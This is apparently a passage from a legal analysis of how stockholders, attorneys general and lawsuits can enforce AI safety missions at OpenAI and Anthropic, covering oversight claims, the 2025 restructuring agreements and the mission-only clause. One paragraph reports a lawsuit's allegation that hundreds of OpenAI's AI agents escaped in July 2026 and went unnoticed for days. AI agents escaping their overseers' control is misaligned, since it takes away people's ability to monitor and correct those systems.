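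Suppose engineers at an AI company warned a vice president in a chat channel that a model could help someone attack a power grid, and the warning went no further. A stockholder's section 220 demand would probably not uncover it. If the safety team had put the same warning in a slide deck for the board, the stockholder would have a good chance of getting the deck. The company could insist on confidentiality, so the public might learn of the warning only through a lawsuit.

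Omissions from formal records can also be useful. If two years of board minutes record no discussion of safety tests, the stockholder has specific evidence that the directors never considered them. A holder with less than $2 million of stock could use it to recruit others for a joint suit, or to bring a claim that section 367 does not cover.

### Claims that directors failed to oversee the company

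Oversight claims, known as *Caremark* claims after a 1996 Court of Chancery decision, are probably the most important way around the threshold. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors breach their duty of loyalty if they completely fail to set up a system for reporting and control, or if they set one up but consciously fail to monitor it. Stockholders often show this by pointing to serious warnings, or "red flags", that the directors knew about and ignored.

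An oversight claim rests on the ordinary duty of loyalty rather than the PBC balancing duty, so a stockholder with a single share should be able to bring it, subject to the usual conditions for derivative suits. Directors who act in bad faith may be personally liable for damages, which can help a stockholder take control of the case away from the board. The directors of a PBC would probably argue that an oversight suit about AI safety was really a balancing claim, so the complaint would need to focus on monitoring and the law.

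Winning such a case is very hard. The *Caremark* opinion called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law". A board that sets up a serious monitoring system and reads the reports will usually avoid liability, even if it then makes poor decisions.

Two cases about physical safety show what kind of shareholder claim can proceed. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a claim against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The plaintiff had obtained board records that showed no food safety committee and no regular board discussion of food safety. Managers had followed some food safety rules, but this was no substitute for a system of board oversight. In 2021, the Court of Chancery allowed a similar claim against Boeing's directors after two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft killed 346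 people. Both decisions relied on the fact that safety was central to the business and that regulators set rules for it.

An oversight claim is much stronger if the company broke positive law, meaning a binding rule such as a statute, because directors who knowingly let the company break the law act in bad faith. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed an oversight claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product hackers had used to break into many customers' systems. The claim was weak partly because the stockholders had not alleged that the company broke any cybersecurity law.

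A stockholder in an AI company could have the same problem if their only complaint was that the board accepted too much risk. Safety statutes can change that. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large developers of advanced AI models to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. If a company skipped a test that its framework required, it could violate the statute as well as its own policy. Proof that directors knew and did nothing would support an oversight claim. The company could still openly weaken the framework, within the statute's limits, and then follow the weaker version.

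Fan and Nguyen, in a law article on the governance of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, propose amending corporate law to require a board-level AI safety committee at AI startups. Under such a rule, a court could identify one kind of oversight failure by checking whether the committee existed, which is much simpler than deciding whether a board had paid enough attention to a new kind of risk. But a committee that met and approved everything would also help the directors defend themselves.

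### What a court could order

A balancing claim is unlikely to win damages unless the directors had a conflict of interest. Damages in a derivative suit go to the corporation, and section 365(c) removes most of the directors' liability. A mission breach may also have made the company richer, in which case there is no financial loss to repay.

A court could instead declare that the directors breached their duty, order them to reconsider a decision with proper information, or block a release while the case continued. To get that last order, a stockholder would have to show that the case had a reasonable chance of succeeding, that the release threatened harm that money could not repair, and that this harm outweighed the harm from delay. Catastrophic risk is good evidence of irreparable harm. But a judge would have to weigh disputed technical claims within days and might hesitate to overrule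 a board that had its own experts.

Timing is another obstacle. The MPower investors sued on 6 August 2025, more than four months after the deal, and asked for a fast schedule, which the court refused on 21 August. The investors later dropped their request for an injunction, and the final decision came almost a year after they sued. An AI company can announce and release a model on the same day. A court could order the company to switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it could not recall a model once people had downloaded its weights, the numbers that make it work.

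Delaware courts can remove directors only in narrow circumstances. Under section 225(c), a stockholder can seek a director's removal only if the director has been convicted of a felony connected with their duties or a court has already ruled that they breached the duty of loyalty. The court hearing the removal request must also find that the director did not act in good faith and that removal is necessary to prevent irreparable harm to the corporation. An ordinary failure to balance competing interests would rarely meet these conditions.

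Stockholders may be most likely to succeed through a settlement. Boeing's directors settled in 2021 for $237.5 million, which insurers paid to the company. Boeing also agreed to add a director with aviation safety experience and to create an ombudsperson program for certain employees. Stockholders of an AI company might obtain outside testing or a stronger safety committee through a similar settlement. But to have the bargaining power to get those terms, they would need a claim that could survive a motion to dismiss.

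### Will anyone sue for the mission?

Shareholders have financial reasons to favor profit, as Not For Private Gain stressed in arguing against OpenAI's restructuring, and those reasons also discourage them from suing. A suit that delayed a profitable release could reduce the value of the plaintiffs' own shares. An investor with $2 million of Anthropic stock would also bear the cost and risk of a suit that mostly benefited other people. Lawyers who normally work for a share of the damages would have little reason to take the case, although Delaware courts can award fees for a nonfinancial benefit to the company.

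*Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, a Harvard Law Review survey, begins its discussion of AI companies with a related idea, "amoral drift". The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term to describe how a company can lose its social aims even if many of its shareholders care about them. Each small shareholder may accept a high takeover bid from an unscrupulous buyer, because one person's refusal would not stop the sale. Shareholders deciding whether to join an expensive lawsuit face much the same incentives.

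Anthropic's listing weakens this argument, because a plaintiff no longer has to be a giant investor. A foundation, a religious order or a group of former employees could buy $2 million of stock mainly to watch over the mission. They could sell the shares later, though possibly at a loss. Under section 327, they would have to buy before the decision they want to challenge.

The founders' gifts could create many more potential plaintiffs. Lichtenberg reports that each of the seven co-founders owns about 240 million Class A shares and has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. At the price on 4 December, 80% of one founder's Class A shares was worth about $22 billion, and a charity that received one ten-thousandth of that would own enough to sue. But a charity that hopes for more gifts may not want to sue Anthropic. Rijo reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, votes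 the Anthropic shares that two charities own. The right to sue under Section 367 depends on who owns the shares, not who votes them, so this arrangement alone would not stop those charities from suing.

The low threshold therefore makes it plausible that someone will sue to enforce the mission, but it doesn't make the case easier to win. It also lets investors who want less safety sue. The balancing duty protects stockholders' financial interests too, so a hedge fund with $2 million of shares could claim that the board had given up too much revenue for extra testing. A careful board would have the same strong defense against that claim. A rival developer could also buy enough stock to sue, although a court can reject a derivative plaintiff who would not fairly represent the other stockholders.

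Stronger enforcement could harm the mission. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) warn against giving special power to guardians of a company's mission. They conclude that an earlier experiment of this kind harmed investors and achieved the opposite of what the guardians wanted. They are concerned about guardians inside the company, but the threat of lawsuits could also backfire, because directors who expect a stockholder to read their board papers may ask the safety team to put fewer warnings in writing.

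## What power do attorneys general have over an AI company that a charity controls?

The attorneys general of Delaware and California can sue over OpenAI's mission without owning shares, because a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company. Laws much older than the 2025 conditions let them investigate the Foundation and take its directors to court. They have less direct power over the business. To change what OpenAI Group PBC does for its mission, they generally have to go through the Foundation.

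### Where the authority comes from

The Delaware Department of Justice represents "all of humanity" in OpenAI's case, and its authority to do so comes mainly from court decisions. In *Oberly v. Kirby*, the state's attorney general challenged a stock deal between a family foundation and its insiders. The Delaware Supreme Court judged the foundation's directors by the rules for corporate directors, which are more forgiving than those for trustees. These rules include the business judgment rule, which can therefore protect the OpenAI Foundation's directors too.

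California's authority comes from the Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act, which covers "foreign" nonprofits (those formed outside California) if they do business or hold charitable assets in the state. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with its headquarters in San Francisco. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, names the nonprofit as an example of a foreign corporation that the act covers. OpenAI would now find it awkward to argue that the act does not apply to its nonprofit, although a company cannot expand an official's legal powers by signing a memorandum.

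### What an attorney general can do

The table lists the main powers and their legal basis. The sections of California's Corporations Code were written for nonprofits formed in California, so their use against the Foundation is open to dispute.

| Power | California | Delaware |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Government Code, section 12588 | Title 29, section 2504 |
| Compel documents and testimony | Government Code, sections 12588 and 12589 | Title 29, section 2504 |
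| Seek an injunction | Government Code, section 12591; Corporations Code, section 5142 | Court of Chancery's general powers (Title 10, section 341) |
| Seek removal of a charity's directors | Corporations Code, section 5223 | Court of Chancery's general powers |
| Recover charitable assets | Corporations Code, sections 5142 and 5233 | Court of Chancery's general powers |
| Seek revocation of the charter | None over a Delaware corporation | Title 8, section 284 |

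An investigation can change a company's plans before anyone files a lawsuit. Jennings spent more than a year reviewing OpenAI's restructuring and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to analyze it. Her office credits "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta for OpenAI's decision to keep the nonprofit in control.

Attorneys general can also get much more information than stockholders can. Section 12588 lets California's attorney general demand information from the charity and from other companies and people who know about its affairs. An order under section 12589 has the force of a subpoena, and a court can enforce it. An attorney general could therefore obtain internal chat messages that a stockholder probably couldn't get through a request for records.

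Removing directors is harder. California's section 5223 allows it only for fraud, dishonesty, a gross abuse of authority or a breach of certain duties. Delaware has no statute that expressly lets its attorney general seek to remove a charity's directors, so the state would have to rely on the Court of Chancery's general power over charities.

The court has used that power over a charity that owned a large technology company. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a Delaware nonprofit, owned the defense contractor Hughes Aircraft. Howard Hughes was the institute's only trustee, and he died in 1976 without a clear successor. The attorney general took part in the litigation that followed, and in 1984 the court appointed eight trustees. They sold Hughes Aircraft to General Motors the next year for about $5 billion. But the court was filling a vacancy, and it would be far more reluctant to remove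 sitting directors because an attorney general disagreed with them about the risks of AI.

A court can order the return of charitable property that has gone into private hands. In a 1953 case, the California Supreme Court upheld the transfer of the Los Angeles County Pioneer Society's property to another historical society after members had tried to dissolve the Pioneer Society and divide its assets among themselves. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to Bonta's office, argues that this case is irrelevant to the company's restructuring. The company says its charitable assets are mainly the nonprofit's shares in the business, and that the nonprofit received fair value, based on an independent valuation, for what it transferred in 2019.

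On that view, an attorney general should mainly ask whether the charity got a fair price. But OpenAI's critics think the nonprofit's most important asset was its control over how the company develops AGI. *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977) gives them some support. A California appeals court held that a charity formed to run a hospital could not lease it out and spend the rent on medical clinics instead, even though clinics are also a good cause. A court could similarly find that OpenAI's nonprofit must try to influence how AGI is built, and cannot only give money to health care. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI's stated purpose is a beneficial outcome for humanity, and its certificate allows more than one way to pursue that.

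California's attorney general also generally has ten years to sue to enforce a charitable trust or recover a charity's property, under section 12596 of the Government Code. If a claim arose when OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in March 2019, the state would have until March 2029 to bring it, unless the California agreement prevented it.

### Could Delaware revoke OpenAI's charter?

Section 284 of the General Corporation Law lets Delaware's attorney general ask the Court of Chancery to revoke any corporation's charter for "abuse, misuse or nonuse" of its powers. This is one of the few powers in the table that apply to the PBC directly, and it applies equally to Anthropic.

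Delaware's courts have treated revocation as an extreme remedy for sustained wrongdoing, so it is not a realistic response to an unsafe release. In *Craven v. Fifth Ward Republican Club* (1958), for example, the Court of Chancery said that continued serious crimes by a corporation's agents could justify it. One reckless board decision, or many that an attorney general considered too risky, would be much less serious than that.

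Revocation could also make the public less safe. If the court revoked the Foundation's charter, someone would have to take over its stock, and the PBC would keep operating while its controlling owner was in liquidation. If the court revoked the PBC's charter, its models would still exist. A receiver would normally try to get a good price for them, and the highest bidder might be a less careful developer. The court could put conditions on a sale, but an order against the Foundation's directors would be simpler and quicker. The threat of revocation might help somewhat in negotiations if OpenAI repeatedly and knowingly broke the law.

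### From the Foundation to the business

An attorney general has indirect power over the PBC through the Foundation's directors. The attorney general can sue those directors if they breach their duty to the mission, and the Foundation's Class N stock lets them appoint and remove the PBC's directors. OpenAI told Bonta's office that the nonprofit would be able to remove the PBC's directors "at any time, for any reason". The stock is a charitable asset, so the Foundation's directors have to use it for the mission.

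Suppose the PBC's board decides to release a model without a safety test that OpenAI's own experts consider essential. The Foundation's directors know about the decision but never discuss it. Only stockholders can sue the PBC's directors for neglecting their balancing duty, but an attorney general could allege that the Foundation's directors breached their own duty by ignoring a serious threat to the mission. A court could order them to consider the matter properly, and they could then halt the release or replace the PBC's board.

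As a stockholder, the Foundation could also sue the PBC's directors. If the Foundation's directors refused because they would be suing themselves, an attorney general could ask the court to let someone independent decide whether to sue. This conflict could easily arise because, when the restructuring closed, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, the chair of the Safety and Security Committee, also sat on the PBC's board. An attorney general supervises these directors' work for the Foundation, but the decisions they make for the PBC are those of a different corporation.

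If the Foundation's directors discussed the missing test and concluded that releasing the model served the mission, the business judgment rule would probably protect them. Even a judge who found a breach would probably only order them to decide again. Generally, no one outside the attorney general's office can force an attorney general to bring the case.

Attorneys general cannot use charity law to supervise how a PBC pursues its mission if no charity controls the company. Anthropic is an example, because no charity appoints its directors. A charity that merely owns some Anthropic stock does not change this. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a less certain case, because it elects some of Anthropic's directors and exists to serve a public purpose. An attorney general might argue that it is a charitable trust, but even if that argument succeeded, the state would gain authority over the trustees,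 not the company. Attorneys general can still enforce consumer protection and AI safety statutes against any developer.

### Which state's law governs the directors?

Delaware and California both supervise the OpenAI Foundation, a Delaware nonprofit, but their rules differ. Under the internal affairs doctrine, courts apply the law of the state where a corporation was formed to the relations among the corporation, its directors and its owners. This spares directors from conflicting rules in the states where the company operates. OpenAI could use the doctrine to argue that California has no authority to tell the Foundation's directors how to do their jobs.

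In April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets, arguing that the internal affairs doctrine did not apply. In its May response, OpenAI referred to the doctrine's "purported inapplicability" but did not argue the point. It said in a footnote that such questions were "not profitably addressed" while it was cooperating with both attorneys general. OpenAI avoided a fight with Bonta without conceding that California law governed its board. Five months later it signed the California agreement, which states that California supervises the nonprofit but describes the directors' fiduciary duties as duties under Delaware law.

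Case law offers some support to each side. In *VantagePoint v. Examen* (2005), the Delaware Supreme Court refused to apply a California voting rule to a Delaware corporation, even though the rule was meant for companies with most of their business and owners in California. In *Friese v. Superior Court* (2005), a California appeals court allowed a claim under the state's insider trading law against insiders of a Delaware corporation. The court reasoned that the law protected the public and did more than regulate the company's internal affairs.

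The Supervision Act looks more like the law in *Friese*, because its purpose is to protect charitable assets for the public. California therefore has a strong case for investigating the Foundation and suing to stop misuse of its assets. The state's case for removing a director under section 5223 is weaker, since who sits on the board is a classic internal matter. A California court might well allow the state to sue and then apply Delaware law to decide whether the directors breached their duties.

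The difference could matter in a dispute over OpenAI's contract with Cerebras, a chip company. Russell reports in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that in May 2026 the coalition EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to investigate. Cerebras listed Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo among its investors. The coalition said their holdings triggered section 5233 of the Corporations Code, California's rule on self-dealing by a nonprofit's directors.

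Section 5233 is strict. A fair deal can satisfy it if the board approves the deal in advance, without counting the interested directors' votes, after learning the material facts and reasonably investigating whether a better deal was available. But OpenAI could argue that, whatever the deal's terms, section 5233 does not apply because the Foundation is a Delaware corporation. If the PBC signed the contract with Cerebras, OpenAI could also argue that the charity did not deal with its own directors. Bonta could still use his investigative powers to find out what the Foundation's board knew.

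### Who else can enforce a charity's mission?

Section 5142 of California's Corporations Code gives a short list of people who can sue over a breach of a charitable trust. It includes the attorney general, the charity's directors and officers, its members if it has any, and anyone with a contractual or property interest in the assets.

A dissenting director is probably the most useful of these plaintiffs, because a director sees board papers. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), the California Supreme Court let a minority of a college's trustees sue to stop the majority from changing its purpose. The same court held in *Turner v. Victoria* (2023) that a director who has sued does not lose standing merely by losing their seat. Otherwise a board could end a lawsuit by voting out the person who brought it. This rule could protect a Foundation director who sued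 over an unsafe release, though OpenAI would again argue that Delaware law applies.

An attorney general can also authorize a private person, called a relator, to sue on the state's behalf. Musk applied for this status, and Bonta's office refused in April 2025. According to an excerpt of the refusal quoted in OpenAI's letter to Bonta, the office said that questions about the nonprofit's tax-exempt status were for the Internal Revenue Service.

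Donors' enforcement rights are narrower. A donor who makes an ordinary gift generally has no right to supervise how the charity spends it. A donor who attached conditions to the gift may be able to enforce them, as a California appeals court held in *L.B. Research and Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (2005). Musk had to show that he had attached such conditions.

### Musk v. Altman

Musk's federal lawsuit, filed on 5 August 2024, is the fullest attempt so far by a private person to enforce OpenAI's charitable mission. He said he had given $38 million on the condition that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit. He mainly claimed that Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust by building a for-profit business with the money. He also alleged fraud and unjust enrichment, and accused Microsoft of helping with the breach.

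Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring in March 2025 because the existence of a charitable trust "remains a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. But she wrote that if the donations had created a trust, "the balance of equities would certainly tip toward plaintiffs" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). She was therefore inclined to stop the plan if someone with standing could prove a trust existed.

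Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI continued after the attorneys general set their conditions in 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025), published the day after the restructuring closed, quoted his lead lawyer, Marc Toberoff, as saying that the attorneys general "cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct". OpenAI (2025) had already asked the judge to rule without a trial that Musk lacked standing and that there was no charitable trust for him to enforce. In January 2026 the judge denied that motion and granted part of a similar one from Microsoft (order published by FindLaw). According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, she rejected OpenAI's argument that Musk lost his standing by donating through an intermediary, though she called the evidence about the terms of his gifts unclear.

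On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony in Oakland, nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The charitable trust claim had a three-year time limit, so it had to have arisen after early August 2021. According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), OpenAI argued that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had created the for-profit in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 led OpenAI to remove the caps on profits. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims.

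Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to The American Bazaar. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, Fortune (2026) reported. Appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact, and when Musk should have known about the alleged breach is largely a question of fact. Even if he won the appeal, the case would likely return to the trial court. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Weighs in on a Possible Appeal by Elon Musk*, said it was "not quite clear" whether the courts would ever consider the substance of the case.

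The jury did not decide whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI's leaders breached it, or whether the 2025 restructuring was lawful. The judge had started to hear evidence on remedies when the jury returned its verdict. An expert for Musk had traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, but no court ruled on whether that money should go back to the charity. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt called the result "a substantive one", because in his view Musk had saved his claims to use against a competitor. The finding suggests that jurors doubted Musk's account of what he knew and when, but it is very little evidence of whether OpenAI kept to its mission.

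Neither attorney general was a party to the case, so the finding that Musk sued too late does not bind them. California's ten-year limit is also much longer than the one he missed. The trial gave them new evidence, including a journal from OpenAI's early days in which Brockman wrote that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit without Musk. EyesOnOpenAI (2026), which represents more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic organizations, cited evidence from the trial when it asked Bonta on 6 May to revisit his agreement with the company.

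### Suing without relying on the mission

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a California statute against unlawful and unfair business practices. It names the OpenAI Foundation and the PBC as defendants, but the statute also applies to companies that no charity controls and whose charters state no public benefit.

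Much of the complaint's evidence comes from the companies. It quotes their executives' warnings about catastrophe and cites a statement in Anthropic's share offering that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. It also describes an escape by hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents in July 2026, which it says the company discovered only days later. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the practices the complaint calls unlawful include developing AGI and self-improving AI systems. No defendant had responded when that report appeared the next day.

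The nonprofits have their own problem with standing, because since 2004 private plaintiffs under this statute, unlike the attorney general, have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice. The California Supreme Court made this easier for organizations in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) by holding that staff time spent responding to a threat to an organization's mission can count as such a loss. The nonprofits must then persuade a judge that building advanced AI is unlawful or unfair, although California has no statute that simply bans it. The judge might also think that the legislature should decide whether to freeze a whole industry. But the court could resolve the case without having to decide what OpenAI's mission requires.

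## What did OpenAI promise California and Delaware, and how binding is each promise?

Jennings and Bonta never had to prove in court how far their powers over OpenAI extend, because the company accepted their conditions in October 2025. OpenAI's signed agreement with the California Attorney General has 28 numbered paragraphs. The first 21 contain OpenAI's commitments and a few rights for the attorney general. In paragraph 22, the attorney general promises not to object to the restructuring if certain conditions hold. The last six cover court disputes, termination and similar matters.

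The Delaware statement has nearly the same terms as California's agreement. Not For Private Gain compared the two documents in September 2026 and found a California counterpart for each of Delaware's first 19 paragraphs. Only California obtained a promise to keep OpenAI's headquarters in the state. Because Delaware's document is a statement by the attorney general rather than an agreement between two parties, Jennings may have a weaker claim for breach of contract than Bonta. She would more likely rely on her authority over the Foundation's directors.

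### The legal form of each promise

OpenAI wrote some of its promises into the PBC's certificate of incorporation, which binds the PBC's directors. Others depend on contracts between the Foundation and the PBC. Most of the rest are undertakings to the attorneys general, and one is little more than a vague aim. The table covers the terms that matter most for safety, including those on the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the Foundation's board.

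| Legal form | Paragraph (California / Delaware) | Term | What would count as a breach | Who could act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate | 7 / 5 | The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or take certain other steps | The PBC acts without approval | The Foundation; an attorney general, through the Foundation; perhaps other stockholders |
| Certificate | 8 / 6 | PBC directors may consider only the mission on safety and security issues | Directors weigh profit in a safety decision | The Foundation; other stockholders; an attorney general, through the Foundation |
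| Contract | 9 / 7 | The SSC has an approval right over the PBC's safety and security actions | The PBC releases a model that the SSC has refused to approve | The Foundation; an attorney general, if the contract does not exist or the Foundation will not enforce it |
| Contract | 13 / 11 | The PBC gives the Foundation staff, research and model access free of charge | The PBC refuses a reasonable request | The Foundation; an attorney general, if the Foundation does nothing |
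| Undertaking | 10 / 8 | The SSC's chair stays off the PBC's board but attends its meetings and receives its papers | The chair joins the PBC's board, or the PBC withholds safety papers | Either attorney general |
| Undertaking | 11 / 9 | The SSC can require safety measures, including halting a release | The Foundation removes this power, or materially changes it without advance notice | Either attorney general |
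| Undertaking | 14 / 12 | A second director serves only on the Foundation's board within a year | No such director by 28 October 2026 | Either attorney general |
| Undertaking | 17 / 15 | The PBC publishes a report on its mission every year | A year passes without a report | Either attorney general |
| Undertaking | 18 / 16 | Directors and executives meet the attorney general's staff regularly | They refuse to meet, or withhold timely information | Either attorney general |
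| Undertaking | 19 / 17 | The Foundation gives 21 days' notice before consenting to certain major changes | It consents without full notice | Either attorney general |
| Undertaking | 21 / 19 | Directors who sit on both boards take annual training on their duties | A director misses the training | Either attorney general |
| Loose aim | 12 / 10 | OpenAI continues to reduce risks to teenagers and others | OpenAI stops trying almost entirely | Either attorney general, with difficulty |

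The terms in the certificate are the hardest for OpenAI to disregard, because Delaware courts can treat as void a corporate act that violates them. But in paragraph 8 of its agreement with California, OpenAI promised only that the certificate "contains" a provision requiring directors to consider only the mission in safety decisions, and it kept that promise by filing the certificate on 28 October 2025. If the directors later let profit influence a safety decision, they would violate the certificate, but OpenAI could argue that it had not broken its agreement with the state. Bonta could answer that the parties intended the directors to follow the provision. He could avoid this dispute by pressing the Foundation's directors to enforce the certificate.

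The contracts give the Foundation more power than a minority stockholder normally has. If the Foundation and the PBC disagree about what resources the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides, and the PBC cannot end the contract covering those resources without the Foundation's consent. However, nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the PBC's board, so they would have to enforce the contracts against a company they help run.

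Most of the undertakings are easy to check because they involve dates, meetings and documents. Paragraph 14 is ambiguous, though. It requires "at least one current NFP director" besides the SSC's chair to serve only on the Foundation's board. (NFP, for not-for-profit, is the documents' name for the Foundation.) If "current" means already in office in October 2025, recruiting a new director would not satisfy California. The Delaware Department of Justice's summary of its own version omits that word. The weakness of paragraph 21 is that the PBC's chief compliance officer helps deliver the directors' training, so an employee of the business would be teaching them how to supervise it.

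The OpenAI Charter is harder to classify. In paragraph 4, the PBC agrees to publish the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". OpenAI could argue that it only has to keep the document online. But a lawyer in Jennings's office told the Financial Times that the Charter was "one of the key concessions that we got", as quoted in Not For Private Gain. Even if the agreement requires OpenAI to follow the Charter, a court would have trouble ordering the company to stop competing with a safer rival and start helping it, because the Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements.

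Paragraph 12, on teenagers, is the weakest safety term because it sets no standard that OpenAI's measures must meet. Almost any genuine effort would comply. Yet Bonta described protecting children as his "top priority" when he announced the deal, according to Claims Journal (2026). He would do better to rely on consumer protection law for that.

### The mission-only clause

Before the deal, Tech Policy Press's *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose* called on OpenAI to state in the PBC's certificate that the mission takes absolute priority over profit. The attorneys general obtained that priority only for safety and security issues, through the mission-only clause.

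The clause is in Article III of the PBC's certificate. As quoted by Obsolete, which obtained the certificate, it requires directors to "solely consider the Mission" on these issues, and they "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest".

This ban is stricter than a rule that ranks the mission first. If directors thought two release dates equally good for humanity, a ranking would let them choose the more profitable one, but the clause does not let them use profit to break the tie. The words "any other interest" also exclude the separate interests of employees, customers and people the company materially affects. These people still count, but only as members of humanity, which could matter if a release endangered a small group and helped a great many others.

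Under the clause, a director could still argue that revenue helps the mission because it pays for safety research or keeps OpenAI ahead of less careful developers. OpenAI's leaders gave a similar reason for creating the for-profit subsidiary in 2019. A court could accept revenue as a means of serving the mission while still forbidding directors to pursue it for stockholders' benefit. Because the same sales forecast could serve either purpose, a judge would have to decide which one the directors really had in mind.

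### Can a certificate override the balancing duty?

Paragraph 8 describes the clause as "consistent with" section 141(a) of Delaware's General Corporation Law, which puts the board in charge of a corporation's business but allows exceptions in the certificate. Founders typically use such exceptions to limit the board's powers or give some of them to other people. OpenAI's clause instead limits the reasons for which directors may act.

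A stockholder could argue that the clause is invalid. Section 365(a) says that a PBC's board "shall" balance three interests, and a certificate generally cannot contradict a statute. If the balancing duty is mandatory, the certificate cannot require directors to ignore two of those interests whenever safety is at issue.

OpenAI and the attorneys general could defend the clause on several grounds. Section 141(a) expressly lets a certificate change the board's role. The balancing duty applies to management of the company as a whole, so a board might satisfy it while giving the mission full weight in one area. Investors who bought shares after October 2025 could have read the clause first. Delaware courts also give founders a lot of freedom in writing certificates, and the Delaware Supreme Court took a broad view of that freedom in *Salzberg v. Sciabacucchi* (2020), when it upheld provisions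 about where stockholders could bring certain suits. A court would therefore probably uphold the clause, though none seems to have ruled on one like it.

### An early release under the clause

Suppose OpenAI's board approves the early release described above. Vetted customers get a model that can plan attacks on hospital networks, and the minutes record the $400 million in sales as the main reason. The ordinary balancing duty would allow this, but under the mission-only clause the minutes would be strong evidence of a breach, even if the directors had deliberated carefully.

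The directors would also have less legal protection. Section 365(b) protects balancing decisions, but the clause forbids balancing here. They could still invoke the business judgment rule, but it requires good faith, and directors who knowingly violate their certificate are not acting in good faith. Section 365(c) limits their liability for failing to balance, not for breaking a ban. A stockholder could therefore seek damages if the release had cost the company money, though an order to reconsider the decision without the sales figures would be more useful than damages.

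Directors with better legal advice would record reasons about the mission in the minutes instead. They might write that hospitals need the model to find flaws before criminals do, that vetting lowers the risk, and that a delay would help a less careful competitor. A court would probably accept these reasons unless the plaintiff could show that they were a pretext, and OpenAI could release the same model on the same day.

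The clause would still change what counts as evidence. An email asking how a delay would affect the share price could help prove a breach at OpenAI, though it would be a normal part of balancing interests at another PBC. The directors will know the company's finances from other meetings, so a careful board would make safety decisions separately and keep separate papers and written reasons for them. Not For Private Gain expressed the hope that the attorneys general would require the SSC to document its important decisions as it made them, but the California agreement contains no such requirement.

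The clause also helps a board that decides to wait. A hedge fund could not claim that the directors gave too little weight to the $400 million, because the certificate forbids them to consider stockholders' interest in it.

### Which decisions are about safety and security?

The California agreement does not define "safety and security issues". By September 2026, OpenAI had not said publicly how it interpreted the phrase, according to Not For Private Gain. The company could have settled much of the uncertainty by publishing the contract on the SSC's approval right, which uses similar language.

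A narrow definition would cover specific dangers, such as a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The blog post *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, by thezvi, quotes a warning from the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI might go further and classify pricing, partnerships, launch dates and the allocation of computing power as ordinary business. In the hospital example, OpenAI could say that the board considered only the mission when it decided the safeguards were adequate, then chose the launch date on commercial grounds. If a court accepted this division, the clause would have little effect in cases where safety costs money.

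A broad definition would include any decision that substantially changes the risk. For example, moving half the safety team's computing power to a video product would look like a budget decision, but it could determine whether the team finishes its tests. Not For Private Gain criticized the clause for not explicitly covering lobbying, which could also affect safety if OpenAI opposed a law on testing.

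Paragraph 8 gives some support to the broad view, because the issues it covers include "all actions and decisions" that members of the SSC take in that role. A court could conclude that the PBC's board must treat any matter the SSC takes up as a safety issue. The committee could then bring a launch date under the clause by reviewing it. Rob Wiblin, who hosted the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *OpenAI*, pointed out that if the members could define safety and security for themselves, they could place almost unlimited constraints on releases. OpenAI would reply that the committee can act only within its own authority, so reviewing a commercial decision doesn't give the committee authority over it.

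The broad view is more convincing when the safety team has asked the board to postpone a launch, because the length of the delay determines how much safety work the company can do. The case for including prices or office leases is much weaker.

### The power to halt a release

Under paragraph 11, the SSC can require safety measures, including a halt to a release, even "where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". OpenAI sets those thresholds, but it cannot defeat a halt by showing that the model met them. The committee does not have to prove that harm is likely.

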